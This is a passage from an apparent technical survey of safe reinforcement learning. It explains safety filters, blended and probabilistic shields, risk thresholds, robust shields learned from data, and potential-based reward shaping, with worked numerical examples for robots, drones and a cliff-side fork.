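With α = 0.5 per second, a 10-metre margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, a 2-metre margin by at most 1, and a zero margin not at all. Yun and colleagues apply such a condition at many points along the simulated return. Each condition is a linear limit on the action, and a quadratic-program solver finds the closest action that meets them all. A decision took 0.34 milliseconds for a lane-keeping vehicle and 0.62 milliseconds for a drone with a ten-dimensional state.

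In the lane-keeping task, the verified set measured 0.33 with the trained network and 0.23 with a hand-designed backup controller, and the vehicle's typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. For the drone, which flew a loop under a ceiling, the share of near-ceiling states with a safe return rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. When Yun and colleagues simulated further ahead for the lane-keeping vehicle, the verified set covered 98% of the largest possible one on the cross-section they examined. The guarantee requires a known model without randomness, so it does not cover gusts of wind or faulty sensors.

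### Gradual or all-or-nothing intervention

Goodall's shield leaves the agent in full control until a check fails and then takes over completely. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that such sudden switches make learning unstable. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the agent's action with that of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action

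The weight λ (unrelated to the λ in the safety layer) depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The number p sets how late the intervention starts.

| Safety margin m | λ with p = 1 | λ with p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Blending also reduces exploration. At λ = 0.71, the random variation in the agent's actions shrinks to 29% of its normal spread. The agent learns p along with its policy, within bounds set by the designer, so it can delay the intervention where this raises its return.

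Blending the agent's action with the safe controller's can produce an unsafe action. If the agent steers left around a tree and the safe controller steers right, the average of the two hits the tree. AutoSafe starts from an ellipsoidal safe region with no obstacles inside it, so this particular problem does not arise there. It also keeps a hard switch at the region's boundary, where λ is 1 and the safe controller takes over completely. Any formal guarantee comes from this switch, and the blending only makes the system less likely to reach the boundary.

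To test the effect on learning, Cao and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while the safe controller pulled the cart towards a fixed position. When the task's target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres from that position, with the hard switch, the safe controller's interventions stopped decreasing after about 20,000 steps, and the error in the agent's value estimates rose sharply. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller.

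AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks. Its largest advantage over the hard switch was on a drone, where its return was 741 compared with 17.5. The hard switch did slightly better on a blood-glucose task, and the difference on a four-legged robot was small relative to the variation between runs. On the drone, the hard switch had about 50 violations, so either its safe controller or the timing of the switch failed. AutoSafe builds on the same kind of safe controller, so its lack of violations on the drone is an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee.

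These results are a better argument against abrupt replacement than against projection. Cao and colleagues classify both as all-or-nothing, but a projected action does not jump at the boundary. In the server hall, a proposal that overshoots the limit by a hundredth of a degree changes by about 0.003. Blending differs from projection mainly because it starts before the agent has proposed anything unsafe.

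### Filters trained by reward

The shields of Goodall, Yun and Cao all require someone to design and verify a backup controller, at least near an equilibrium. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the filter itself by reinforcement learning. They start from the predictive safety filter, which plans a short sequence of actions at each step. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every predicted state must stay within the limits, and the last state must lie in a set from which the system can stay safe. This planning problem is a quadratic program, and the numbers in its constraints come from a model of the system. Yin and colleagues keep the form of the program but learn those numbers from reward.

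The filter's reward falls by a fixed amount k₁ for each step with a violation and by k₂ times the squared size of its correction. The filter earns a bonus for leaving an action almost unchanged and another for every step the system survives. It receives a further penalty if a severe violation ends the episode, because otherwise it could learn to end episodes early to avoid later penalties.

Safety is therefore only one term in the filter's reward. Ignoring the bonuses and later steps, a correction of size d is worth making only if its penalty, k₂d², is less than the violation penalty, k₁. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 1, allowing a violation earns more reward than preventing it with a correction larger than 3.2. A conventional predictive filter instead treats the limits as constraints that must be met however large the correction. Like any agent that learns from penalties, the learned filter also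 has to cause violations before it can learn to prevent them.

The structure of the filter made a large difference. In the cart-and-pole task, a filter made from an ordinary neural network left up to 9.56% of steps unsafe, while the one built around a quadratic program had no violations in 100 episodes under each condition. That result is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3% of episodes. The conventional filter, which used a simplified linear model of the cart and pole, did worse than both when the proposed actions were very noisy, because its solver found no solution. With little noise, it interfered far less than the trained filters.

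Yin and colleagues also give a test that can certify a filter after training. It searches for a state in the safe region and a proposed action that would still take the system out of the region after filtering. If a mathematical bound shows that no such pair exists, the filter is safe for every proposed action. The test assumes linear dynamics, which the simulated cart and pole do not have. It also assumes a solver that runs until it converges, whereas about 10 iterations were enough in training. Because the test needs the equations of the system, someone without a model can train such a filter but cannot certify it.

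## Shields when outcomes are random or the model is wrong

At the fork, a shield that guards against every possible outcome blocks both the ledge and the detour. A probabilistic shield blocks only actions that make a violation too likely. Its safety model therefore has to include each possible outcome and its probability.

Before the agent acts, the shield computes a risk for each available action. It looks ahead over a fixed number of steps, the horizon:

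Rₖ(s, a) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Rₖ₋₁(s′)

Rₖ(s) = the lowest Rₖ(s, a) of any action a available in s

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Rₖ is the risk of a violation within k steps. Rₖ is 1 in an unsafe state for every k, and R₀ is 0 in every other state. The shield calculates the risks for one step, uses them to calculate the risks for two steps, and continues up to the horizon.

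The second line takes the lowest value, so the result assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses this assumption but mentions the opposite one, in which the agent later behaves as dangerously as it can. The opposite assumption would give a stronger guarantee but block far more actions.

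The horizon has to be finite because anything with a tiny chance of going wrong at every step almost certainly goes wrong eventually, so over an unlimited future nearly every action looks unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life. But a shield whose horizon is too short misses danger. If the car from the first section holds its speed 50 metres from the cliff, it goes over the edge almost three seconds later, even if it then brakes fully. A shield with a two-second horizon would find no violation and let the car hold its speed.

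### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an absolute threshold, the shield allows every action whose risk is at most a fixed limit. At the fork, the risks are 0.05 for the ledge, 0.01 for the detour and 0 for standing still. A limit of 0.03 blocks only the ledge, so the agent takes the detour. A limit of 0.005 blocks both routes, so the agent stands still. If it has to take one of the routes, it has no permitted action left. Könighofer and colleagues handle this case by allowing the safest action, here the detour, although its risk is twice the limit.

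A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available. Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

| Threshold | Allowed if the agent can stand still | Allowed if it must take a route |
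|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 0.03 | detour, standing still | detour |
| Absolute, 0.005 | standing still | nothing (falls back on the detour) |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | standing still | detour |
| Relative, δ = 0.1 | standing still | ledge, detour |

The relative rule works badly when one action has no risk, because any multiple of zero is still zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which every test environment had a risk-free policy, and the relative shield allowed no risky action whatever the value of δ. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and random outcomes.) An additive threshold avoids the problem by allowing any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest available risk.

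A relative threshold can also be too lenient. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.8 if the safest action in that state has a risk of 0.4.

### Small risks add up

None of these thresholds limits the risk of a whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four states in a row. In each, action A is safe and action B has a 0.1 chance of causing a violation. The designer wants a risk of at most 0.1 over the four steps. A shield that checks each action separately allows B every time, since the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that always takes B will cause a violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

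Longer runs make this worse. The table gives the probability of at least one violation when every step carries the same risk.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

The first row covers a robot that makes 100 trips along the detour. Every trip satisfies a limit of 0.03, but the robot has a 63% chance of falling at least once.

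Designers can divide the limit on total risk by the number of steps, so a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 steps allows each action a risk of at most 0.00001. This bounds the total but leaves most of the allowed risk unused. The shield would block a single action with a risk of 0.005, even if the agent took no risks afterwards and so stayed well within the total limit.

Heck and colleagues found that when a shield limits only the risk of single actions, the risk of a whole run can far exceed its intended limit. In one of their environments, a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The risk limit for the whole run was 0.01, but a shield with an additive threshold allowed practically all the actions of an agent trained only for reward. The run's total risk was 0.479, the same as without a shield, presumably because no single action added enough risk to reach the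 threshold.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

To bound the risk of a run, a shield must account for the risk the agent has already taken. In the four-state example, it should allow B once and then allow only A. The shield may therefore permit different actions in the same state, depending on how the agent got there.

Alshiekh and colleagues' original shields kept every agent safe and never interfered with one that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a safety violation, there is an environment where no shield can do both, even if it has memory.

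The proof needs only five states. A coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, and each room has a safe door and a trapdoor. The probability of falling must not exceed 0.5. An agent that uses the trapdoor in only one of the rooms falls half the time, which is within the limit, so the shield must not interfere with it. Since that room could be either one, the shield has to allow both trapdoors. But then an agent that always uses the trapdoor falls every time. The shield can't block only that agent, because an agent's history in one room doesn't show what it would have done in the other.

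The shield has to assume something about how the agent would have acted in the other room. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It never blocks an agent that is within the limit, but in this example it allows both trapdoors. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the riskiest behaviour in the other room. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but here it blocks both trapdoors, even though one would be acceptable.

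They avoid both extremes by building up the list of permitted choices gradually. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it tries adding the choices that the agent proposed, together with the histories that led to them, one at a time. It calculates the risk of the most dangerous agent that the enlarged list would permit, and keeps the new choice only if this risk is within the limit. If the agent first proposes the left trapdoor, the shield allows it from the next episode on and permanently blocks the right one. A useless choice proposed early can therefore block a useful one later.

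The shield has to wait until the episode ends to add anything. If it updated immediately, it would open the left trapdoor when the agent was in the left room and the right trapdoor when the agent was in the right room, so the agent could fall every time.

In the battery environment, with the limit of 0.01, this shield reduced the total risk from 0.479 to 0.010. It allowed 79% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerated no risk. The difference was larger in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, where a version built in advance from recorded behaviour allowed 66% of the actions of an agent trained only for reward, compared with 21% for the zero-risk shield. The total risk with this version was 0.200.

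### A budget that the agent spends

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent a violation budget, which is the highest probability of a violation allowed from its current state onward. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, and no state may have a budget below the lowest probability of a violation achievable from it.

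In the four-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v, where v is the budget for the next safe state. This is within 0.1 only if v is 0, so the agent has to take A from then on. With a starting budget of 0.2, v can be 0.11 after the first B and 0.012 after the second, which is too little for a third. Taking B twice has a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

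The budget also resolves the two-room case. The agent has to divide its allowance before the coin toss, for example 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the shield doesn't need information about what the agent would have done in the other room. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof, which concerns shields whose only inputs are the agent's history and current choice. The paper proves that every agent that respects its budget stays within the limit. The agent can also match the return of the best safe policy if the shield's risk values are exact and its simplified description of the states omits nothing relevant.

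The drawback is that learning is harder, because the agent must choose budgets as well as actions. The experiments set the budgets by a rule of thumb.

### Hazards missing from the model

All these guarantees hold only if the safety model is right. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly. If the model omits a hazard, the shield can increase the danger. For example, if rocks hit one traveller in ten on the detour and the model leaves this out, the detour's true risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, about twice that of the ledge. A shield with a limit of 0.03 still blocks the ledge and sends the agent down the detour.

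Testing can reveal such a hazard but cannot rule one out. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that no amount of data proves a transition is impossible, because it may not have happened yet. A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 in 100, about 370 trials with the same result rule out any other result with 95% confidence. If it is 1 in 100,000, about 370,000 trials are needed. The designer has to choose the minimum without evidence from the data, so the workaround replaces the assumption that the model is complete with a weaker assumption that is also untested.

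### Probabilities estimated from data

Even with a complete list of outcomes, someone has to estimate how likely they are. If a robot's true risk of falling is 0.05 each time it takes the ledge, there is a 19% chance that it falls at most once in 60 test runs. One fall gives an estimated risk of 0.017, so a shield with a limit of 0.03 would wrongly allow the route.

A robust shield replaces the single estimate with an interval and assumes the worst value in it. For one fall in 60 trips, the 95% interval reaches up to 0.089, so the shield blocks the ledge. It blocks the detour as well. Even if the robot never fell in 60 trips there, the interval would extend to 0.06. After 300 trips with 3 falls the upper end is 0.029, and the shield allows the detour. (For a model with many transitions each interval has to be wider, so that all of them are right at once with the desired confidence.)

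*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares the two approaches in three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. Shields built on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when data were scarce. The robust shields met the threshold at every sample size for which they could be built. With few samples, however, they were overcautious, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes per run and averaged three runs, which is too few to detect a small risk, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiment is.

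Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea when the agent cannot collect new data and must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. They add the shield to methods that improve an existing policy but, where data are scarce, keep to the old behaviour or penalise untested behaviour. The shield also restricts the old policy, in case it was unsafe. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average performance and the average of the ten worst runs. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than a typical unshielded run, at every dataset size. In a frozen-lake task with little data, the shielded agents avoided the holes in the ice but never reached the goal. With enough data, agents with and without shields performed about equally well.

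These results are encouraging, but Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the reward, which was negative only in unsafe states, so a positive average does not show how often violations occurred. Their shield requires lists of the unsafe states and all possible transitions. It ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so its risk limit (0.2 in three of the four environments) covers only future risk from each state, not risk over the whole run. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the action that comes closest and any others within a small margin of it.

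Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use recorded transitions to estimate a probabilistic safe set for systems with continuous states. From every state in this set, some choice of actions keeps the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 steps is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The method needs an initial safe set and known features (numbers computed from the state and action) in which the transition probabilities are linear. Its theorem covers a set fixed in advance, with fresh data for each stage of the calculation. Hashimoto and colleagues state that it does not certify a shield that reuses data and is updated repeatedly while the agent learns.

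### Late or incomplete observations

A correct model still gives the wrong answer if the shield starts from the wrong state. Suppose the ledge is icy one day in five, and the chance of a fall is 0.2 on icy days and 0.0125 on dry days. The average risk is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05, as before. With a risk limit of 0.03, a shield that can detect ice allows the ledge on dry days. A shield without an ice sensor has to use the average, so it blocks the ledge every day. If a faulty sensor always reports a dry ledge, the shield lets the agent walk onto the ice.

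When observations are incomplete, the shield can track all the states the agent might be in and check each action against them. This makes it block more actions, as with the missing ice sensor. Carr and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

Delays have a similar effect. At 80 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in half a second. If a reading that is half a second old shows the car 40 metres from the cliff, the car is now 29 metres away and needs 31 metres to stop. The shield can correct for this by running the safety model forward from the old reading, using the actions the agent has taken since, and checking every state the car may have reached.

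Könighofer and colleagues use a related calculation in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake has to collect its own apples without crashing. A snake chooses its direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risks at the next crossing for every position the other snake might reach by then, weighted by probability. It can repeat the calculation when the other snake turns and can no longer reach some of those positions. However, the shield receives correct positions throughout the game, and the researchers leave imperfect information to future work.

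### Blocking too much

A shield that allows no risk can make a task almost impossible. One of Heck and colleagues' environments is a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125, which is within a limit of 0.2. The zero-risk shield blocked 98% of its actions, while the shield built from recorded choices and their histories blocked 3%.

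Part of the difference comes from that shield's memory of the agent's history. A version without this memory blocked 26% of the actions at the same limit. At a limit of 0.1, the version without memory was as strict as the zero-risk shield and allowed 2% of the actions, while the shield with memory allowed 20% and used the full limit.

When a shield blocks too much, the simplest remedy is to tolerate more risk, and this sometimes helps. In Snake, an agent whose shield had a limit of 0.01 earned slightly less reward during training than one with a much looser shield, because the snake held back from apples and its opponent finished first. If the blocking comes from uncertainty about the probabilities, more data will reduce it without any change to the limit. A designer should find out whether the limit or the uncertainty is responsible before relaxing the limit.

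### Computing time

Looking further ahead takes more time. Könighofer and colleagues analyse only the states that the snake could reach soon, instead of calculating the risks for every state in advance. They timed 200 calculations for each horizon on an ordinary laptop. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds, and the slowest took minutes.

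The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. On these figures, a computer ten times as fast would extend the horizon by only about six steps. The length of the snakes made little difference to the time, even though the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. An earlier shield for a similar map covered all states in advance and took about six hours to compute, with a horizon of only ten steps.

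The shield's calculations can take arbitrarily long, so the agent can need to act before the shield has finished. The method therefore suits a factory robot that can wait at a junction but is dangerous for a car on a motorway.

Heck and colleagues' shields do most of their computation in advance. In environments with up to 87,000 states, they checked between 700 and 2,600 actions a second, including the time spent on simulation. Storing the permitted histories took up to about 430 megabytes of memory. In most cases, the shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

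*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the look-ahead with a learned estimate. The agent chooses between options, short routines such as "drive to the next intersection". Hand-written rules give the probability that a single step is safe. A neural network learns from experience to estimate the probability that every step of an option will be safe, so the shield needs no model of how the environment responds. For example, if each of ten steps is safe with probability 0.99, the whole option is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

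The experiments used a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger of two maps, the shield reduced violations by 87% compared with an agent that chose between the same options without a shield, and by 83% compared with one trained by a Lagrangian method. There were almost no violations when the network had learned its estimates before training began. The experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

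This shield also makes less safe options less likely instead of blocking them outright. It multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This works well when some options are almost certainly unsafe, but it would make little difference at the fork. An agent that chooses the ledge 90% of the time would still choose it 89.6% of the time, because the two options' safety estimates, 0.95 and 0.99, are nearly equal.

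### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Every shield described so far needs either a list of unsafe states or rules that identify unsafe steps. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, consider an agent that has neither. Their shield starts empty. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the shield stores the action and the state where the agent took it, and blocks that action in that state from then on. In a simple test environment, agents with this shield took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than agents trained with several established methods.

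The agent has to suffer each accident once. Sharing the table helps a group of agents, because after one has an accident, the others avoid repeating it. If 100 vehicles face the same 500 hazards, they have at most 500 accidents between them instead of up to 50,000. But even one accident may be unacceptable, and the agents will keep encountering rare hazards for a long time.

The shield also has to store the right action. When the car goes over the cliff, its last action was probably full braking, and blocking that action would not prevent the accident. Shperberg and colleagues assume the agent receives a label identifying the catastrophic action. They suggest that in practice a simulator could trace the accident backwards, or experts could investigate it, as they do after plane crashes.

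A table of recorded mistakes can block an action only if the same state occurs again, which practically never happens with continuous measurements. A neural network could recognise similar states and block the action before it causes a second accident, but it could also block safe actions or allow a recorded mistake to be repeated. Shperberg and colleagues propose using the table for recorded mistakes and a network for similar ones, but their experiments use only the table.

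## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Unlike a shield, which restricts actions, reward shaping adds a term to the reward at each step, usually to guide the agent before it reaches its goal. An agent that receives a reward of 10 at the end of a long route and nothing on the way may wander for many episodes before it finds the goal. Extra reward for getting closer helps, but it also changes what the agent maximises, so it may change which policy is best.

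One form of extra reward never does this, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. To each reward they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every state. The designer can choose any potential, such as one based on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with sufficiently higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

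### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T after T steps. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every other potential along the way, and only the two ends remain:

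γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same holds in an episode that never ends, as long as the potential stays within fixed bounds, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. By the same argument, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in any later state s by Φ(s), so the best action there remains the best.

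Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential difference or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy look best. In a particular environment, other additions can be harmless. For example, deducting 10 for a fall at the fork lowers the value of the ledge to 7.33 and that of the detour to 6.50, so the ledge is still ahead. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer has to know the task to use that result, but not to use a potential difference.

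The potential must be zero at the end of the episode, a condition that is easy to forget. Suppose the potential rises to 9 just short of the goal, and an agent that falls there keeps that potential. The agent then earns almost as much by falling as by reaching the goal. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts this credit on the last step.

Breaking the condition can also push the agent towards safety. If the potential is −50 for a fallen agent and zero at the fork and the goal, the ledge loses 0.05 × 0.95⁴ × 50 = 2.04 and the detour loses 0.33, so the detour scores higher, at 6.24 against 5.70. This potential amounts to a penalty of 50 for falling, which the theorem does not cover.

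### An unsafe best policy stays unsafe

For safety, the theorem leads to a short argument:

1. Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.
2. Any policy that is best under the shaped reward is therefore also best under the task reward.
3. Every policy that is best under the task reward causes violations more often than the designer accepts.

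So every policy that is best under the shaped reward also causes too many violations. The first premise is the theorem, and the second follows from it. The third depends on the task. It is true at the fork if the designer accepts a risk of at most 0.03, but false wherever the safest route also gives the most reward.

No potential escapes this argument, however well it marks the danger. Suppose a designer gives the fork a potential of 2, every position on the detour 2, and every position on the ledge −20. The goal and the fall both have a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. An agent that takes the ledge receives these extra rewards:

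| Step on the ledge route | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| From the fork onto the ledge | 0.95 × (−20) − 2 = −21 | −21.00 |
| Along the ledge | 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1 | 0.95 |
| Along the ledge | 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1 | 0.90 |
| Off the ledge, by arriving or falling | 0 + 20 = 20 | 17.15 |
| Total | | −2.00 |

The agent loses 21 when it steps onto the ledge and gets nearly all of it back by the end, even if it falls, for a total of −2 after discounting. On the detour, it loses 0.1 on each of the first seven steps and 2 on the last, which also comes to −2 after discounting. If it stands still forever, it loses 0.1 per step, and the discounted total is again −2. The ledge is now worth 5.74 and the detour 4.57, so the ledge is still ahead by 1.17.

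### A head start in learning

Shaping can still help an agent find the best policy sooner. Q-learning corrects each estimate by an amount proportional to its error, and with shaping this error can be written in two ways:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

= r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second line is the ordinary error, without shaping, for estimates that are higher by Φ. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and receives shaping rewards therefore makes the same corrections as an agent that receives none but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proves this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, along with the result that the two agents behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

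The ideal potential of each state is its value under the best policy. With that potential, the expected immediate shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one, so the agent can choose the best action without looking ahead. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can also shorten training.

A starting estimate affects behaviour only until experience corrects it. If the agent uses the potential that marks the ledge with −20 as its starting estimates, both routes start at 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step onto the ledge lowers the ledge's estimate at the fork to −0.1, while one step onto the detour lowers the detour's estimate only to 1.99. The agent then favours the detour, which may well prevent some falls early in training. Its occasional random trips along the ledge gradually correct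 the estimates until the ledge has the higher one. If training stopped before then, the agent would be safer than the best policy only because it had not finished learning.

A poorly chosen potential can also slow learning. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shaping reward for a step is positive only if the potential grows by more than about 5%. A move that raises the potential from 8 to 8.2 brings the agent closer to the goal, but its shaping reward is 0.95 × 8.2 − 8 = −0.21. The best policy is still the same, but the agent may need longer to find it.

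Potential-based shaping may speed up learning only slightly for complex robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that it speeds up learning only marginally but is much less sensitive to the size of the added terms. The theorem suggests this is because the best policy stays the same even when the potential is made ten times larger, while increasing an ordinary bonus that much could define a different task.

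### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In one version, the agent received extra reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded during the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

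In an invented example, the goal is 30 steps away and gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent can also ride in a circle, moving closer to the goal for 20 steps and further away for the next 20.

| Extra reward | Return for riding to the goal | Return for circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 for each step closer | 3.34 | 5.50 |
| Potential of −0.1 per step of distance | 3.74 | 3.00 |

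The bonus for progress makes circling the best policy. Potential-based shaping raises the returns of circling and riding to the goal by 3 each, so riding to the goal still returns 0.74 more.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the underlying rule that, in a task without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. A potential difference satisfies this rule because the agent finishes the loop at the same potential where it began. The bonus for progress breaks the rule because it adds up to 2 on every lap.

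Safety bonuses can fail in the same way. If an agent gets a reward for each step away from a cliff and no penalty for each step towards it, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by walking towards the cliff and away again.

### Shaping and penalties

Under shaping, the agent that stepped onto the marked ledge regained the lost reward when it left, but a safety penalty of 50 for a fall is permanent. Policies that fall more often lose more reward, so a penalty can change how policies rank.

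Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, use a chain of four states to show how a larger penalty can change the best policy. In the version without randomness, the agent can enter an unsafe state for a total penalty of 1 or reach its goal for a total penalty of 2, and either one ends the episode. The best policy is to enter the unsafe state, until the penalty for doing so exceeds 2 and going to the goal becomes best. Potential-based shaping could not produce this switch, because it would change both totals by the same amount.

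Unlike the size of a potential, the size of a penalty can therefore change which policy is best. In methods that weigh reward against a penalty, small penalties often lead to unsafe policies and large ones to overcautious agents that rarely finish the task, according to *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025).

Much of the safety literature also calls penalties "reward shaping", so a reader who knows the theorem could wrongly conclude that penalties leave the best policy unchanged. The wording varies even among theorists. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses "reshaped" for an earlier method in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its safety budget. This is the largest possible penalty, and it does not use a potential function.

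### A potential over accumulated cost

Yu and colleagues' own reward is harder to classify because it does contain a potential difference. They study tasks that run without resets and have a limit on average cost. For example, a wireless transmitter might have to save power while keeping its average delay below a bound. At each step, a constraint score g between −1 and 1 measures how far the agent is within the limit (positive) or over it (negative). The long-run average of g must be at least zero.

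They add a running total z to the state. It starts at zero, rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays within it. The reward for each step becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step. The signs are the reverse of those in Ng and colleagues' formula because a high Φ is bad here, and there is no discounting. The added terms again cancel in pairs, and over the whole run the agent collects

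total task reward − Φ(final z)

When the terms added by ordinary shaping are summed over an episode, only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. In Yu and colleagues' method, the starting potential is zero and the final potential remains. Each added term has the form of a shaping term, but their sum is a penalty that depends on how much the agent violated the constraint. The penalty can therefore change the best policy, as Yu and colleagues intend.

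They choose a potential that is zero when z is zero or negative and then rises, slowly at first:

Φ(z) = Λz² / (2W) for z between 0 and W

Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z above W

W is the square root of the number of steps, and Λ is the highest penalty per unit of violation. The choice of Λ assumes that some policy stays within the limit by a known average margin m. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so switching to that policy loses at most 1 in reward per step and gains m of slack. A unit of violation can therefore be worth at most 1/m in reward, and Λ is set to twice that, 2/m.

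With 10,000 steps and m = 0.5, W = 100 and Λ = 4. A hypothetical policy A earns a task reward of 0.7 per step and exceeds the limit by 0.1 per step, while a hypothetical policy B earns 0.65 and meets the limit exactly. A's total task reward is 7,000 and B's is 6,500. But A finishes with z = 1,000, so a penalty of 4 × (1,000 − 50) = 3,800 reduces its total to 3,200, making B better. Setting the final potential to zero, as Ng and colleagues' theorem requires, would add the 3,800 back at the last step and make A better again.

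In a longer run, policy A still loses close to 0.4 reward per step, because the potential keeps growing as long as violations accumulate. A potential with fixed bounds would contribute less and less to the average reward per step as the run got longer.

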